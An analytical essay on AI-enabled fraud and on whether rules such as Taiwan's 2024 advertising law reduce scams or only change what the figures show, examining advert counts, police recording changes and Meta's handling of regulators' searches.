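# Does Regulating AI-Enabled Fraud Reduce Harm or Displace It?

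## AI-enabled fraud, the rules against it, and three ways to read a reported drop

Fraud is deception for gain, and it ranks among the most common crimes in countries that survey for it. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), the British government's plan against it, cites over 4 million offences in England and Wales in the year to September 2025, or 45 per cent of all the crime that the national crime survey estimates. Some fraud involves no contact with the victim, as when a criminal copies a bank card and shops with it. A scam is a type of fraud in which the criminal deceives the victim into handing over money or access to an account. British banks draw a similar line between unauthorised fraud, where the criminal makes the payment, and authorised push payment fraud, where a deceived victim makes it.

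AI-enabled fraud is fraud that uses AI-generated text, images, video or voice to help find, deceive or keep hold of a victim. The term describes the tools, so a bogus investment scheme is the same scheme whether a person or a language model (software that generates text) writes the messages.

Governments have responded with rules for advertising platforms, phone companies and banks, and some report steep falls afterwards. Taiwan's figures show scam adverts down by 94 to 99 per cent since its advertising law. A drop like that may mean that fewer people are losing money, that scammers have moved somewhere the rule does not reach, or that a smaller share of cases is being counted. Telling these explanations apart first requires understanding how a scam works, because most rules affect only one part of it.

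### The stages of a scam

Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, more than to any other kind of fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes how it works. The scammer makes first contact by text message, social media, an advert or a dating app. The conversation soon moves to a messaging service, where the victim often joins a group of supposed investment insiders. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, sees invented profits on the screen and sends more. When a victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees. Finally, they move the money out of reach. Some victims later hear from a firm that offers to recover their losses, which is another scam.

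Other scams are shorter. A fake online shop can go from first contact to payment in minutes, with no conversation. But most scams still fit the same four stages (first contact, conversation, payment, moving the money), and generated content is used differently at each.

AI helps scammers make first contact by mass-producing fake profiles, phishing messages without the old spelling mistakes, and videos of celebrities recommending an investment. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of US adults, 17 per cent of scams began with a purchase on a website, 15 per cent with a phone call, 12 per cent with a social media post and 10 per cent with a text message. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, traces 66 per cent of British authorised push payment cases to online sources and 17 per cent to phone networks. However, the online cases account for only 32 per cent of losses, while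 the phone cases account for 28 per cent.

Text generation probably matters most in the conversation with the victim. Scammers have to keep each victim talking, sometimes for months, and the FBI describes scam centres in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour to do it. According to the same FBI report, chatbots let scammers quickly produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Cloned voices are used in shorter scams, such as "distress" calls in which the caller sounds like a grandchild or other relative in trouble. American victims reported losing over $5 million to these in 2025.

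A criminal can also use a cloned voice to request the payment itself, for example by posing as a chief executive and asking an employee for a wire transfer. The City of London Police (2026), the UK's lead force for fraud, has reports from victims who believe criminals used AI-generated audio to get past a bank's telephone security. That would be AI-enabled fraud but not a scam, because the criminal deceives the bank and the customer takes no part.

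Evidence is thinnest on the last stage, moving the stolen money. Fraud groups pay specialists to launder it, according to the Home Office, and much of it crosses borders as cryptocurrency. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the FBI lists fake identification documents among the things scammers generate. Such documents could plausibly help someone open an account to receive stolen money, but how often that happens is unknown.

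### How much fraud involves AI

Nobody knows how much fraud uses AI, and the two main American figures for 2025 differ by a factor of more than five. In a Gallup survey, respondents reported AI or a deepfake (a generated or altered likeness of a real person) in 12 per cent of scams. That figure is based on 472 people whose households had lost money to a scam, with a margin of error of up to 5.2 percentage points either way. The FBI tagged 22,364 (2.2 per cent) of the 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) as "AI related". Those complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3 per cent.

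Part of the gap arises because the FBI's million complaints include ransomware, data breaches and threats of violence, whereas Gallup counted only scams. When the FBI figures are narrowed to investment fraud, the AI share rises to 6.0 per cent of complaints and 7.3 per cent of losses. Another part arises because Gallup asked people directly about AI, whereas the FBI tags a complaint only if it refers to AI, which leaves out victims who never mention it.

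Victims often cannot tell whether scammers used AI. Someone who exchanges messages with a stranger for six weeks sees only the messages, and a person and a chatbot can write identical ones. Victims also cannot see whether scammers used AI to write scripts or pick targets. Generated video and audio have flaws that victims can spot, but fewer each year. Many victims learn about the AI only when they learn about the fraud. The City of London Police describe one who invested after seeing a video of a celebrity endorsement on social media and only later found warnings that the video was probably AI-generated. Gallup gives the same caution about its own 12 per cent figure.

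The FBI takes the gap between $632 million in AI-tagged investment losses and over $8 billion in all investment losses to show that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That is likely true, but the gap does not show it, because it would be the same if most investment scammers did not use AI.

Both figures can also include cases that didn't involve AI-enabled fraud. Under the FBI's definition, a complaint about a worthless "AI trading robot" would be tagged because it mentions AI, even if a human wrote the whole pitch. Some victims will also blame AI for a fake that somebody made by hand. So neither figure is a strict minimum, although undercounting seems to be a much larger problem.

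### Where the rules act

Six kinds of rule come up again and again.

| Kind of rule | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser verification | A platform must check who an advertiser is before running the advert. | First contact |
| Platform liability | A platform that leaves scam adverts up pays fines or shares responsibility for victims' losses. | First contact |
| Sender and caller registration | Organisations register the names or numbers they use for texts and calls, so that networks can block or flag impostors. | First contact |
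| Bans on AI voices in automated calls | Callers may not play a generated voice to people who have not agreed to it. | First contact |
| Labelling | Adverts must disclose generated or altered people. | First contact, and the victim's judgement afterwards |
| Bank reimbursement | Banks refund some or all of what a deceived victim sent, which gives them a reason to stop suspect payments and close the accounts that receive them. | Payment and moving the money |

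Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, in force since 31 July 2024, combines the first two with labelling. According to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* (2024), a law firm's summary that covers the implementing rules in draft, platforms must verify advertisers' identities and disclose whether an advert uses deepfake technology or AI-generated images of people. Platforms have 24 hours to act once the police or another authority notifies them of a fraudulent advert. A platform that misses the deadline can be fined NT$500,000 to NT$10 million (about US$16,000 to US$320,000), or up to NT$100 million for severe breaches, and becomes jointly liable with the advertiser for the damage to people the advert misled. The act also puts duties on banks, telecom companies, cryptocurrency businesses and online shops. A fall in Taiwan's total fraud after July 2024 could therefore come from one or more of these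 measures.

Only two of the six kinds of rule, the voice bans and the labels, are specific to AI. The others apply equally to a stolen photograph, a hand-typed message and a deepfake. This is sensible policy, since a victim's loss is the same in each case, but it means that a fall in scam adverts after a verification rule does not show whether AI-enabled adverts fell faster, slower or at all. Scammers have every reason to leave a label off, so the labelling duty mostly gives platforms another ground for taking an advert down.

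Five of the six measures in the table also act on first contact, and hardly anything acts on the conversation that follows, which scammers move to a private messaging service as soon as they can. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) describes further British plans for phone networks, including tracing calls back to their source and managing phone numbers through a central tool, and these too concern first contact. A scammer who loses one way of reaching people still has the script, the fake platform and the accounts for receiving money, and needs only another way to reach them.

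### Three readings of a drop

If a country introduces advertiser verification and the police then record half as many scams that began with an advert, the drop has three possible explanations.

The first is prevention, meaning that scams that would have happened did not. The second is displacement, in which the measure moves fraud to another channel, place, time, method, type of scam or victim. The Home Office expects some displacement, warning in its strategy that "defensive measures rarely stop criminals for long." Its example is two-factor authentication (the one-time code that a bank sends to a customer's phone), which criminals got around by tricking people into reading out the code or by hijacking their phone numbers. The strategy has no figures for how much fraud moved and how much stopped, and that proportion determines whether a control was worth having.

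The third is a change in reporting or recording, with the fraud itself unchanged. Recorded fraud is fraud that victims report and an authority then enters in its statistics, so it depends on three quantities:

*recorded fraud = actual fraud × reporting rate × share recorded*

The reporting rate is the share of victims who tell a given authority, so it depends heavily on which authority is chosen. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent of scams were reported to someone, usually a bank, but only 13 per cent were reported to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) or federal law enforcement. The share recorded depends on the recording rule, which determines which reports the authority counts as offences. The identity assumes one report per fraud, but the FBI warns that some people complain twice. Where they do, the "rate" becomes reports per fraud and is slightly too high.

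With invented numbers, each reading can produce the same halving:

| | Scams from adverts | Scams from phone calls | Reporting rate | Share recorded | Recorded advert scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 90% | 180 |
| Prevention | 500 | 1,000 | 20% | 90% | 90 |
| Displacement | 500 | 1,500 | 20% | 90% | 90 |
| Less reporting | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 90 |
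| Narrower recording | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 45% | 90 |
| A mixture | 800 | 1,100 | 12.5% | 90% | 90 |

An official who sees only the last column cannot tell the rows apart. The mixture is the most likely case in practice. In it, 200 advert scams have gone, but 100 of them have become phone scams, so the rule has prevented only 100 of the original 1,000. A headline of "down 50 per cent" would therefore describe a rule that prevented 10 per cent of scams. Most of the difference comes from reporting, as we can see by writing each quantity in the identity as a ratio of after to before: 0.5 = 0.8 × 0.625 × 1.

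That equation has no separate term for displacement, so whether displacement shows up depends on which fraud is counted. "Actual fraud" falls if it means advert scams and stays level if it means all scams. Even a count of all scams misses differences in the size of losses. On UK Finance's percentages, the average case that starts on a phone network costs about 3.4 times as much as one that starts online. If the 500 scams in the displacement row each cost as much as the average phone scam, total losses would rise by about 27 per cent while the recorded advert figure halved.

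The share of frauds that victims report can also rise or fall when the amount of fraud hasn't changed. British reports of romance fraud rose by 29 per cent in 2025, to 10,784, and the police attributed part of the increase to victims' greater awareness and confidence, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* (2026). A publicity campaign for a new rule could raise the reporting rate enough to hide a real fall in fraud.

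Counts of AI-enabled fraud also depend on how often somebody notices the AI and mentions it. The City of London Police found that reports in which the victim identified AI rose from 193 to 956 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between the financial years 2024-25 and 2025-26. Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the UK's financial regulator was warning consumers of a rise of almost 400 per cent in a year. Criminals very probably did use more AI. But if victims had recognised it in 2 per cent of cases one year and 10 per cent the next, the count would have grown about fivefold with no change in the fraud. Better fakes would lower the count because fewer victims would notice the AI, and a government that had just passed a labelling law could easily mistake the drop for success.

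## First check: which number fell

Taiwan's falls of 94 to 99 per cent were in the number of adverts that a government computer scan flagged as probable scams. Nobody loses money to an advert until they answer it and pay. So before asking why a number fell, it helps to ask what it measures and how far removed that is from someone losing money.

### From adverts to victims

Six indicators turn up in official claims. The table starts with the one furthest from harm.

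| Indicator | What can change it while the next indicator stays the same |
|---|---|
| Adverts detected | The authority scans more adverts, or scammers reword theirs so that the scan misses them. Platforms remove as many as before. |
| Adverts removed | A platform accepts weaker proof, or removes adverts before anyone has seen them. Users have no more and no fewer to report. |
| User reports | A new app makes reporting easier, or a few volunteers report thousands of adverts. Most of them have lost nothing, so the police hear nothing. |
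| Police reports | Publicity persuades more victims of small frauds to come forward. Total losses hardly move. |
| Money lost | A handful of victims lose enormous sums. The number of victims hardly moves. |
| People defrauded | This is the harm itself, but only surveys come close to counting it, and they have errors of their own. |

Taiwan illustrates the second row. In April 2023 its financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Commission, started telling Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Google about suspect investment adverts. The two companies removed 1,363 in about six weeks, against 39 a month earlier, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Removals rose 35-fold because the regulator had started looking for scam adverts, not because the adverts had multiplied at that rate. Detection also did not always lead to removal, as Meta removed 83 per cent of the adverts that the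 regulator flagged and Google only 24 per cent.

The number of removals also depends on how certain a platform must be before it bans an advertiser. Fortune (2025), citing internal documents, reports that Meta required 95 per cent certainty of fraud. With an 80 per cent threshold, Meta would have removed more advertisers even if the number of scams had not changed.

The number of user reports can depend on very few people. Taiwan's public reporting site, Fraudbuster, had received 1,105,170 reports by July 2026, and the authorities confirmed 542,082 of them as fraud. Eight people had each sent in more than 10,000, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026), a press release. Those eight account for at least 7 per cent of all reports, so the number of new reports could drop noticeably when one of them takes a break.

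Police reports measure harm more directly but miss most of it. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *亞洲詐騙報告 台灣篇* (2024), a survey of 5,003 people in Taiwan, 83 per cent had not reported scams to law enforcement.

Advert counts are still useful. They arrive weekly, long before any survey, and adverts were the main way into one large type of fraud. Of the victims of online investment scams in July 2024, 97.9 per cent first met the scam through an advert on a Meta platform, according to the National Police Agency's *劉世芳：內政部公布打詐儀錶板 提升全民防詐意識* (2024), which announced a public dashboard of fraud figures. If such adverts had almost vanished, the number of victims should have fallen a lot too, unless scammers reached people another way.

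### Taiwan's law and the claims made for it

Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act grew out of a 2024 public deliberation on deepfake adverts. According to Audrey Tang, the digital minister until May of that year, the act's requirement to verify every advertiser was a response to that deliberation. The government proposed the act in May, and the legislature passed it in July.

Taiwan already had some advertiser verification. A Reuters investigation based on four years of internal Meta documents, republished by the insurance magazine Carrier Management, describes a 2023 Taiwanese law that required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Google had allowed only licensed firms to advertise financial services in Taiwan since 2022, according to an August 2024 statement by the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

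The act came into force on 31 July 2024, but the detailed duties on platforms came later. The Ministry of Digital Affairs first had to decide which platforms to cover. Its *一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準* set the test as platforms that scammers were likely to use for adverts and whose monthly visitors exceeded 5 per cent of the population. Facebook, Instagram, Line, TikTok, Google and YouTube, which belong to four companies, met it. The detailed rules took effect on 30 November 2024, according to the ministry's *數位發展部業務概況報告* (2025), a written report to the legislature. From then on, the verification and takedown duties applied, with verification covering both the advertiser and whoever paid for the advert. Platforms also had to draw up a fraud prevention plan and publish regular transparency reports. The draft rules that Baker McKenzie summarised also required platforms to recheck advertisers' details at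 least four times a year.

Tang dates the start of the verification rule to January 2025, but the companies did not submit their fraud prevention plans until May 2025, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. A before-and-after comparison could therefore use any of several cutoff dates, and the choice can change the result.

The fines came later still. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about US$33,000) because two adverts did not disclose who had placed and paid for them, according to the Taipei Times. That summer it added NT$2.5 million for late removals. Taipei's city government had sent Meta 1,623 adverts to take down, and Meta missed the 24-hour deadline on 77 of them, according to DKI APCSS (2026), a US defence department study centre. Meta blamed the city's paper notices, since staff had to retype web addresses and confused characters such as 1, I and l. The added NT$2.5 million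 brought the total to NT$18.5 million, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows* (2025).

This is little money for Meta. According to the internal documents, the adverts in Taiwan that broke its rules on false advertising or banned products were worth about $342 million a year. The threat of fines mattered far more. Meta staff wrote that regulators had threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

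The ministry has made two sets of claims. In late 2025 it told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam adverts by 96 per cent and impersonation adverts by 94 per cent over the past year. In July 2026 it gave weekly figures:

| | Highest week of 2024 | Weekly average, January 2025 | Weekly average, June 2026 | Fall from the highest week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment adverts | 77,484 | 5,282 | 388 | 99% |
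| Impersonation adverts | 38,139 | 902 | 670 | 98% |

The January 2025 column comes from the report to the legislature. By then the investment count had fallen by 93 per cent and the impersonation count by 98 per cent, four months before the first fine and two months after the detailed duties began. The 94 per cent claim for late 2025 is odd because, measured from the same peak, it would mean about 2,300 impersonation adverts a week, more than twice the January figure. Either those adverts came back during 2025 or the ministry used a different baseline.

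### What the scan counts

The ministry has run the scan, which it calls "fraud pattern analysis", since December 2023. Software collects online adverts automatically, sorts them by type, scores their risk and passes the high-risk ones to the police and other agencies. Leaving aside false alarms, the weekly count is a product of three things:

*adverts detected = adverts scanned × share that are scams × share of those scams that the scan recognises*

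Only the middle term describes how common scam adverts are. The ministry published its weekly averages without the number of adverts scanned, which has almost certainly changed. In March 2024 the scan covered over 10,000 adverts a day and flagged about 1,000, or about 7,000 a week, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda has developed fraud analysis and AI anti-fraud radar tools*. At that size, the software would have had to flag almost every advert it scanned to reach 77,484 investment adverts in a week. So the scan probably grew a lot before the peak, and that growth may explain some of the peak. A second government system, run by the National Institute of Cyber Security, checked 30,000 items a day in May 2024 and later up to 40,000, according to GovInsider's *Taiwan's digital ministry uses AI to combat online fraud and deep fakes*. If the main scan grew in the same way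 and stayed large, its size doesn't explain the fall since the peak, but if the ministry later scanned fewer adverts, the smaller scan explains part of the fall.

The share of scams that the scan recognises could have dropped too. In February 2025 the ministry published the words most common in fraudulent adverts and websites ("immediately" and "join") and other warning signs, such as a site that consists of one long page (Taipei Times, 2025). The public could use this list to spot scams, but scammers could also use it to avoid detection. More importantly, the ministry passes the fraud patterns it finds to the platforms, which use them to train their filters and write detection rules, according to a September 2026 statement by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. This is a sensible way to remove scams, but it makes the filters best at catching the adverts that the ministry's scan looks for, so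 the scan's count will tend to fall faster than the total number of scam adverts.

Other official counts of scam adverts fell by less or rose. In April to June 2024 the police asked Meta to take down 46,517 investment scam adverts, according to the National Police Agency's *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告 國內知名人士重複遭冒用* (2024). DKI APCSS cites a police figure of 26,000 scam adverts that Meta removed between March and June 2025. That is about 44 per cent lower, though the first figure counts requests and the second counts removals. The Financial Supervisory Commission's tally for Meta and Google was 23,330 adverts in January to May 2025, 7.1 per cent more than a year before, according to the financial reporter 陳 (2025).

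The regulator's figure measures how many adverts its staff and partners can process, so it doesn't refute the ministry's. They have been processing about a thousand a week, and if that is the most they can handle, their weekly total will stay near a thousand whether scammers are running five thousand adverts or fifty thousand. But the figure also shows how easily a different government office could have announced a rise.

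Meta's removals rose as well. It took down 10.9 million scam adverts in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, 3.1 million of them in 2026, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026). That is about 355,000 a month up to the end of 2025 and 477,000 a month afterwards. In 2026 Meta removed roughly a hundred times as many adverts each week as the ministry's scan found. One explanation is that Meta now blocks most scam adverts before the scan can reach them, which would be good news. Another is that scammers are submitting many more.

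### Why a peak week makes a bad baseline

The ministry compares the single worst week of 2024 with the average week of a later month. This exaggerates any real fall and can show one even if nothing has changed, because an unusually high week is usually followed by more ordinary ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose an authority finds these numbers of scam adverts over eight weeks: 2,000, 3,000, 2,000, 9,000, 3,000, 1,000, 2,000 and 2,000. The average is 3,000. Over the next two months the average is again 3,000, so nothing has improved, yet the authority can announce a fall of 67 per cent from the peak. If a new rule really does halve the adverts, to 1,500 a week, the announcement becomes 83 per cent. In general, where *d* is the true fall and *k* is the peak divided by the average:

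*headline fall = 1 − (1 − d) ÷ k*

The ministry's announcements give the peak but not the average for 2024, so *k* is unknown. Here is what its investment figures would mean under different assumptions:

| Assumed average week in 2024 | Fall by January 2025 | Fall by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 77,484 (every week as bad as the peak) | 93% | 99% |
| About 15,500 (a fifth of the peak) | 66% | 97% |
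| About 7,700 (a tenth of the peak) | 32% | 95% |

The last row is plausible, since the scan was flagging about 7,000 a week in March 2024, although the scan was probably smaller then. The baseline matters a lot for the January 2025 claim but much less for the June 2026 one, because a count of 388 is low by any standard.

A fairer comparison leaves out the peak. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the monthly average fell by 93 per cent for investment adverts and by 26 per cent for impersonation adverts. The celebrity deepfakes that prompted the law are presumably mostly impersonation adverts. So the part of the problem most closely tied to AI may have improved least once the rules were in place, perhaps because most of the easy gains had come earlier.

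### Meta's own test of verification

Meta ran tests of what verification does by itself. In Taiwan and Singapore, according to the internal documents, it immediately cut scam adverts by as much as 29 per cent, which is a long way from 93 or 99. (Many of the blocked adverts simply ran in other countries instead.)

Other measures must explain some of the gap. While verification was being introduced, the ministry was also scanning adverts and sending them to the platforms, members of the public were reporting them through Fraudbuster, and internet providers were blocking fraudulent websites. The ministry had opened a reporting mailbox for public figures in May 2024, and 44 celebrities were using it by August. Meta was adding facial recognition to catch adverts that misuse famous faces. But it would take about eight measures, each removing 29 per cent of the adverts that the earlier ones had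 left, to reach 93 per cent.

Meta's figure describes the immediate effect of verification, which probably changes over time. Verification also makes later bans more effective. Before it, a banned scammer could open a new account with another email address. With verification, the scammer needs another checked identity after each ban, so the effect can build over months. It could also fade if scammers learn to buy or borrow verified accounts.

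The definitions also differ. Meta's staff found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that refers to totals, verified advertisers produced a third of it, and blocking every unverified advertiser would have cut it by no more than two-thirds. "Problematic" covers banned products as well as scams, so this is only a rough ceiling on the reduction in scams. The ministry's scan counts adverts that match known patterns of fraud, which may be the crude, mass-produced ones that verification reduces most.

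The baseline could explain most of the remaining difference between the ministry's figure and Meta's. Suppose verification did cut investment adverts by 29 per cent, leaving the 5,282 a week that the ministry found in January 2025. The count before verification would then have been about 7,400, already 90 per cent below the peak. Both figures would be right, and most of the fall to January 2025 would have happened before the verification rule could have caused it. The weekly series for the second half of 2024 would show whether it did.

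Meta had a reason to find a small effect, since it had decided against spending roughly $2 billion to verify all its advertisers worldwide. But its staff wrote the documents for colleagues, and in them accepted that verification reduces scams. The 29 per cent figure is better evidence of the effect of verification alone than anything the ministry has published. The ministry's 99 per cent figure combines the effects of everything that Taiwan and the platforms did in two years, and it covers only one narrow measure.

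### Numbers that the measured party can change

A company can deliberately lower the indicator that regulators judge it by, as Meta did in Japan in 2024. Scam adverts were flooding Facebook and Instagram there, many with AI-generated celebrities, and Meta feared that the government would make it verify every advertiser. Its staff noticed that regulators were judging the company by searching the Ad Library, a public database of the adverts on Meta's platforms.

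According to the internal documents, Meta staff then worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scam adverts in the library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted whatever looked fraudulent, from the platforms as well as the library. They wrote that the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists." Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 scam adverts a week, and none in the last four days of the exercise. A prominent member of the ruling party told a local outlet that fraudulent adverts were already decreasing. Japan did not impose verification. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

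Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this. He said Meta removes the adverts from its whole system, so fewer scam adverts in the library means fewer on the platform. Each deletion does remove an advert from the platform. But the regulators' count shows how far scam adverts have fallen overall only if their searches are a fair sample of all adverts, and Meta had chosen what to delete by copying those searches. If 10,000 scam adverts are running and the regulators' searches return 300, deleting those 300 cuts the regulators' count by 100 per cent and the real number by 3 per cent.

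Meta later changed the library so that any new search made its systems check the resulting adverts again for violations. This surely catches some real scams, but it also means that a regulator who measures the problem by searching helps to remove scams from the sample.

Meta's best-known figures on scams, like police figures, depend on how many people bother to report as well as on how many scams there are. In November 2025 Stone said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent worldwide in 18 months, according to *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* (2025). In early December Meta's figure was more than 50 per cent in 15 months, according to PPC Land (2025), a trade site for online advertising, and later that month Stone gave Reuters 50 per cent in a year. Meta's removals could well have cut the number of scam adverts that people see. But Meta also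 designs the reporting button and decides where it appears, and people may stop reporting if nothing seems to happen, so the global total can't show why reports fell.

It matters who can change a number, as well as how directly it measures harm. Meta could change the Ad Library results, user reports and removals without reducing fraud by nearly as much. The ministry can also influence the figures it is judged by, since it decides how much to scan, what counts as high-risk and which week to compare with. This can distort the figures even if both act honestly.

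Regulators could protect themselves fairly cheaply by publishing how many adverts they scan and keeping some of their search terms from the platforms, then checking whether scams fall as fast under the secret terms as under the shared ones. Better still, they could pay a random group of people to record every advert they are shown, which a platform would find much harder to anticipate. Without such a check, the most useful comparison is with the police figures further down the table, which neither Meta nor the digital ministry compiles. Taiwan's police recorded 43 per cent fewer online and telephone fraud cases in July 2026 than in August 2024, a large fall but less than half the size of the fall in adverts.

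## Second check: whether reporting or recording changed

Police figures are a better guide to harm than advert counts, but they also change when the reporting rate or the share of reports recorded changes.

Within weeks of its anti-fraud act, Taiwan changed its recording rule and gave victims a new reason to report. One set of police figures shows fraud rising sixfold by 2025, while another shows it falling by more than a fifth.

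### What moves the reporting rate

Few victims go to the police, so a small change in the reporting rate has a large effect on recorded fraud. *2024 全球防詐高峰會亞洲場* (林, 2025), a Taiwanese police official's account of an anti-scam summit, cites an international estimate that 7 per cent of victims report to law enforcement. If that rose to 10.5 per cent, recorded fraud would rise by half even if the number of scams stayed the same.

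New hotlines and apps usually raise the reporting rate, though not always by much. In 2026 Taichung's police put QR codes in 2,240 banks and convenience stores so that staff could report suspected fraud immediately. In about six weeks, bank staff used the codes to stop 69 frauds and shop staff reported another six (洪, 2026, *中警打詐有成 上半年財損降逾4成全國最高*). The city's police receive about 1,500 fraud reports a month, so the codes could have added about 3 per cent at most.

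Publicity is harder to allow for, because it can prevent fraud and raise reporting at the same time. The Taiwan Stock Exchange began a campaign against investment scams in late 2024, with songs, snack packets and television adverts. The campaign produced over 236 million impressions within 18 months, according to Chang's *Safeguarding Capital Market Resilience*. Some people who saw it will have avoided a scam, and others will have realised they were already in one.

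Refunds reward reporting more directly. Victims in Taiwan used to wait until prosecutors or a court had taken up the case before they could ask for seized money back. Under the act, the police alert the bank when a victim reports, the bank freezes the receiving account, and it can return whatever the scammers have not yet withdrawn. The procedure appears in the Taichung City Police Department's *臺中市詐騙防制專案報告* (2026), a report to the city council. Someone who reports within hours now has a real chance of getting money back, so reporting probably rose after July 2024, which would hide part of any fall in fraud. (British bank refunds create a similar incentive, but to tell the bank.)

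Merging databases can raise the number of recorded frauds even if victims report them just as before. If banks start passing complaints to the police automatically, the police figures will include people who told only their bank, and people who told both may be counted twice.

Reporting falls when victims decide that the police can't help or that going to them is risky. Since June 2023, Taiwanese police have had to issue a formal warning to anyone who hands over a bank account without good reason. The warning brings five years of restrictions, including no online banking and a cap of NT$10,000 (about US$320) on daily withdrawals. The rule applies even to people who gave a scammer their bank password while applying for a fake job. Taichung's police issued 5,038 warnings in 2025. Fear of a warning may well stop some victims of job scams from going to the police. But the rule is a year older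 than the anti-fraud act, so it can explain a fall in reporting since 2024 only if victims became more aware of it or the police enforced it more strictly.

### The same fraud, counted five ways

In the invented example below, exactly 10,000 people are defrauded every month. Only reporting and recording change.

| What happens | Reporting rate | Share recorded | Recorded fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
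| Starting point | 8% | 25% | 200 |
| A reporting app and a publicity campaign | 10% | 25% | 250 |
| Refunds for victims who report | 12% | 25% | 300 |
| The police start recording every report | 12% | 100% | 1,200 |
| Victims lose faith in the police | 9% | 100% | 900 |

An opposition politician can compare the last row with the first and claim that fraud rose by 350 per cent, while a minister can compare it with the row above and claim that fraud fell by 25 per cent. The politician's figure is an after-to-before ratio of 4.5 = 1 × 1.125 × 4, where the factors are the changes in actual fraud, reporting and recording. Actual fraud did not change, and the fourfold increase in recording accounts for nearly all of the apparent rise.

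### The September 2024 redefinition

Taiwan's experience closely resembles the fourth row. On 1 September 2024, the National Police Agency linked its crime records to the electronic system in which officers log reports. It also switched from counting one offence per case to one per victim, according to a note in New Taipei's police statistics. In practice, each receipt an officer gives to someone reporting a crime now counts as one offence. The total also includes victimless crimes, cases the police open themselves and cases prosecutors assign to them.

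In New Taipei, the country's most populous city, recorded frauds rose from 1,006 in August to 4,472 in September, according to the city police's monthly figures. The New Taipei City Police Department's *114年1-6月新北市詐欺犯罪概況* (2025) gives 3,233 frauds for the first half of 2024 and 19,557 for the first half of 2025, a rise of 505 per cent, which the police attribute to the new definition. In Kaohsiung, the total for the year so far rose from 80 to 174 frauds per 100,000 people after one month under the new rule.

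Counting victims instead of cases explains little of the rise. The New Taipei police recorded 3,856 victims in the 3,233 frauds of early 2024, or about 1.2 each, so counting one offence per victim would have added only about a fifth. Unless the old records left out many of the victims in each case, most of the rise must come from the automatic link. Before the link, many reports had apparently never become crime records.

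The old clearance rates (solved cases as a share of recorded ones) support the same conclusion. New Taipei's rate for fraud was above 90 per cent in every year from 2015 to 2023 and reached 115 per cent in the first half of 2024. It can exceed 100 per cent because old cases count towards the year in which they are solved. Either the police were extraordinarily good at solving fraud or they were leaving unsolved cases out of their records. The rate for 2024 as a whole dropped to 53 per cent.

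A change in reporting or recording can also show up in the figures for other crimes. *114年1-8月新北市整體治安情勢* (2025), the New Taipei police department's bulletin on all crime, compares January to August 2025 with the same months of 2024. Fraud rose by 427 per cent and theft by 207 per cent, but car and motorcycle theft rose by 2.7 per cent, and violent offences went from 30 to 33. A law about scam adverts can't explain the rise in theft. Vehicle theft and violent offences barely rose, probably because the police were already recording almost all of them.

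Prosecutors' workload offers a check from outside the police. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Prosecutorial Statistics (August 2025)* (2025), prosecutors opened 22,821 investigations across all crimes in August 2024 and 24,280 in August 2025, a rise of 6 per cent. Meanwhile, New Taipei's police were recording nearly four times as much crime as a year earlier.

The break also distorts later comparisons. New Taipei recorded 72.5 per cent more fraud in 2025 than in 2024, according to *114年新北市詐欺犯罪概況* (2026), but the new rule covered only four months of 2024. Under that rule, the monthly average fell by about 26 per cent, from about 4,250 frauds in those four months to about 3,160 in 2025.

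### What the 165 dashboard counts

Taiwan's best-known official fraud figures come from a different series, the 165 dashboard, named after the police's anti-fraud hotline. The National Police Agency launched it on 30 August 2024. It counts reports of telephone and online fraud as officers receive them, whereas the crime records assign each offence to the force with jurisdiction.

| Series | What counts as one | Period | National figure |
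|---|---|---|---|
| Crime records, old rule | A case | Up to August 2024 | 37,823 frauds in 2023 |
| Crime records, new rule | A report from a victim, or a case that police or prosecutors open | From September 2024 | 224,290 frauds in the year to August 2025 |
| 165 dashboard | A report of telephone or online fraud | From August 2024 | 19,590 reports in August 2024 |

The 2023 total comes from *新北市詐欺犯罪與防制概況*, an analysis by 劉, a New Taipei police statistician, and the 224,290 figure comes from the Taipei Times. The two systems are hard to reconcile before September 2024. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, found in *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討* that recorded telephone and online fraud passed 20,000 cases in 2023, a record high. The dashboard shows almost as many cases for August 2024 alone. It also shows losses of about NT$13.9 billion (US$430 million) that month, more than the NT$8.9 billion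 in the crime records for all of 2023. Scammers very probably did not take more in that month than in the whole previous year.

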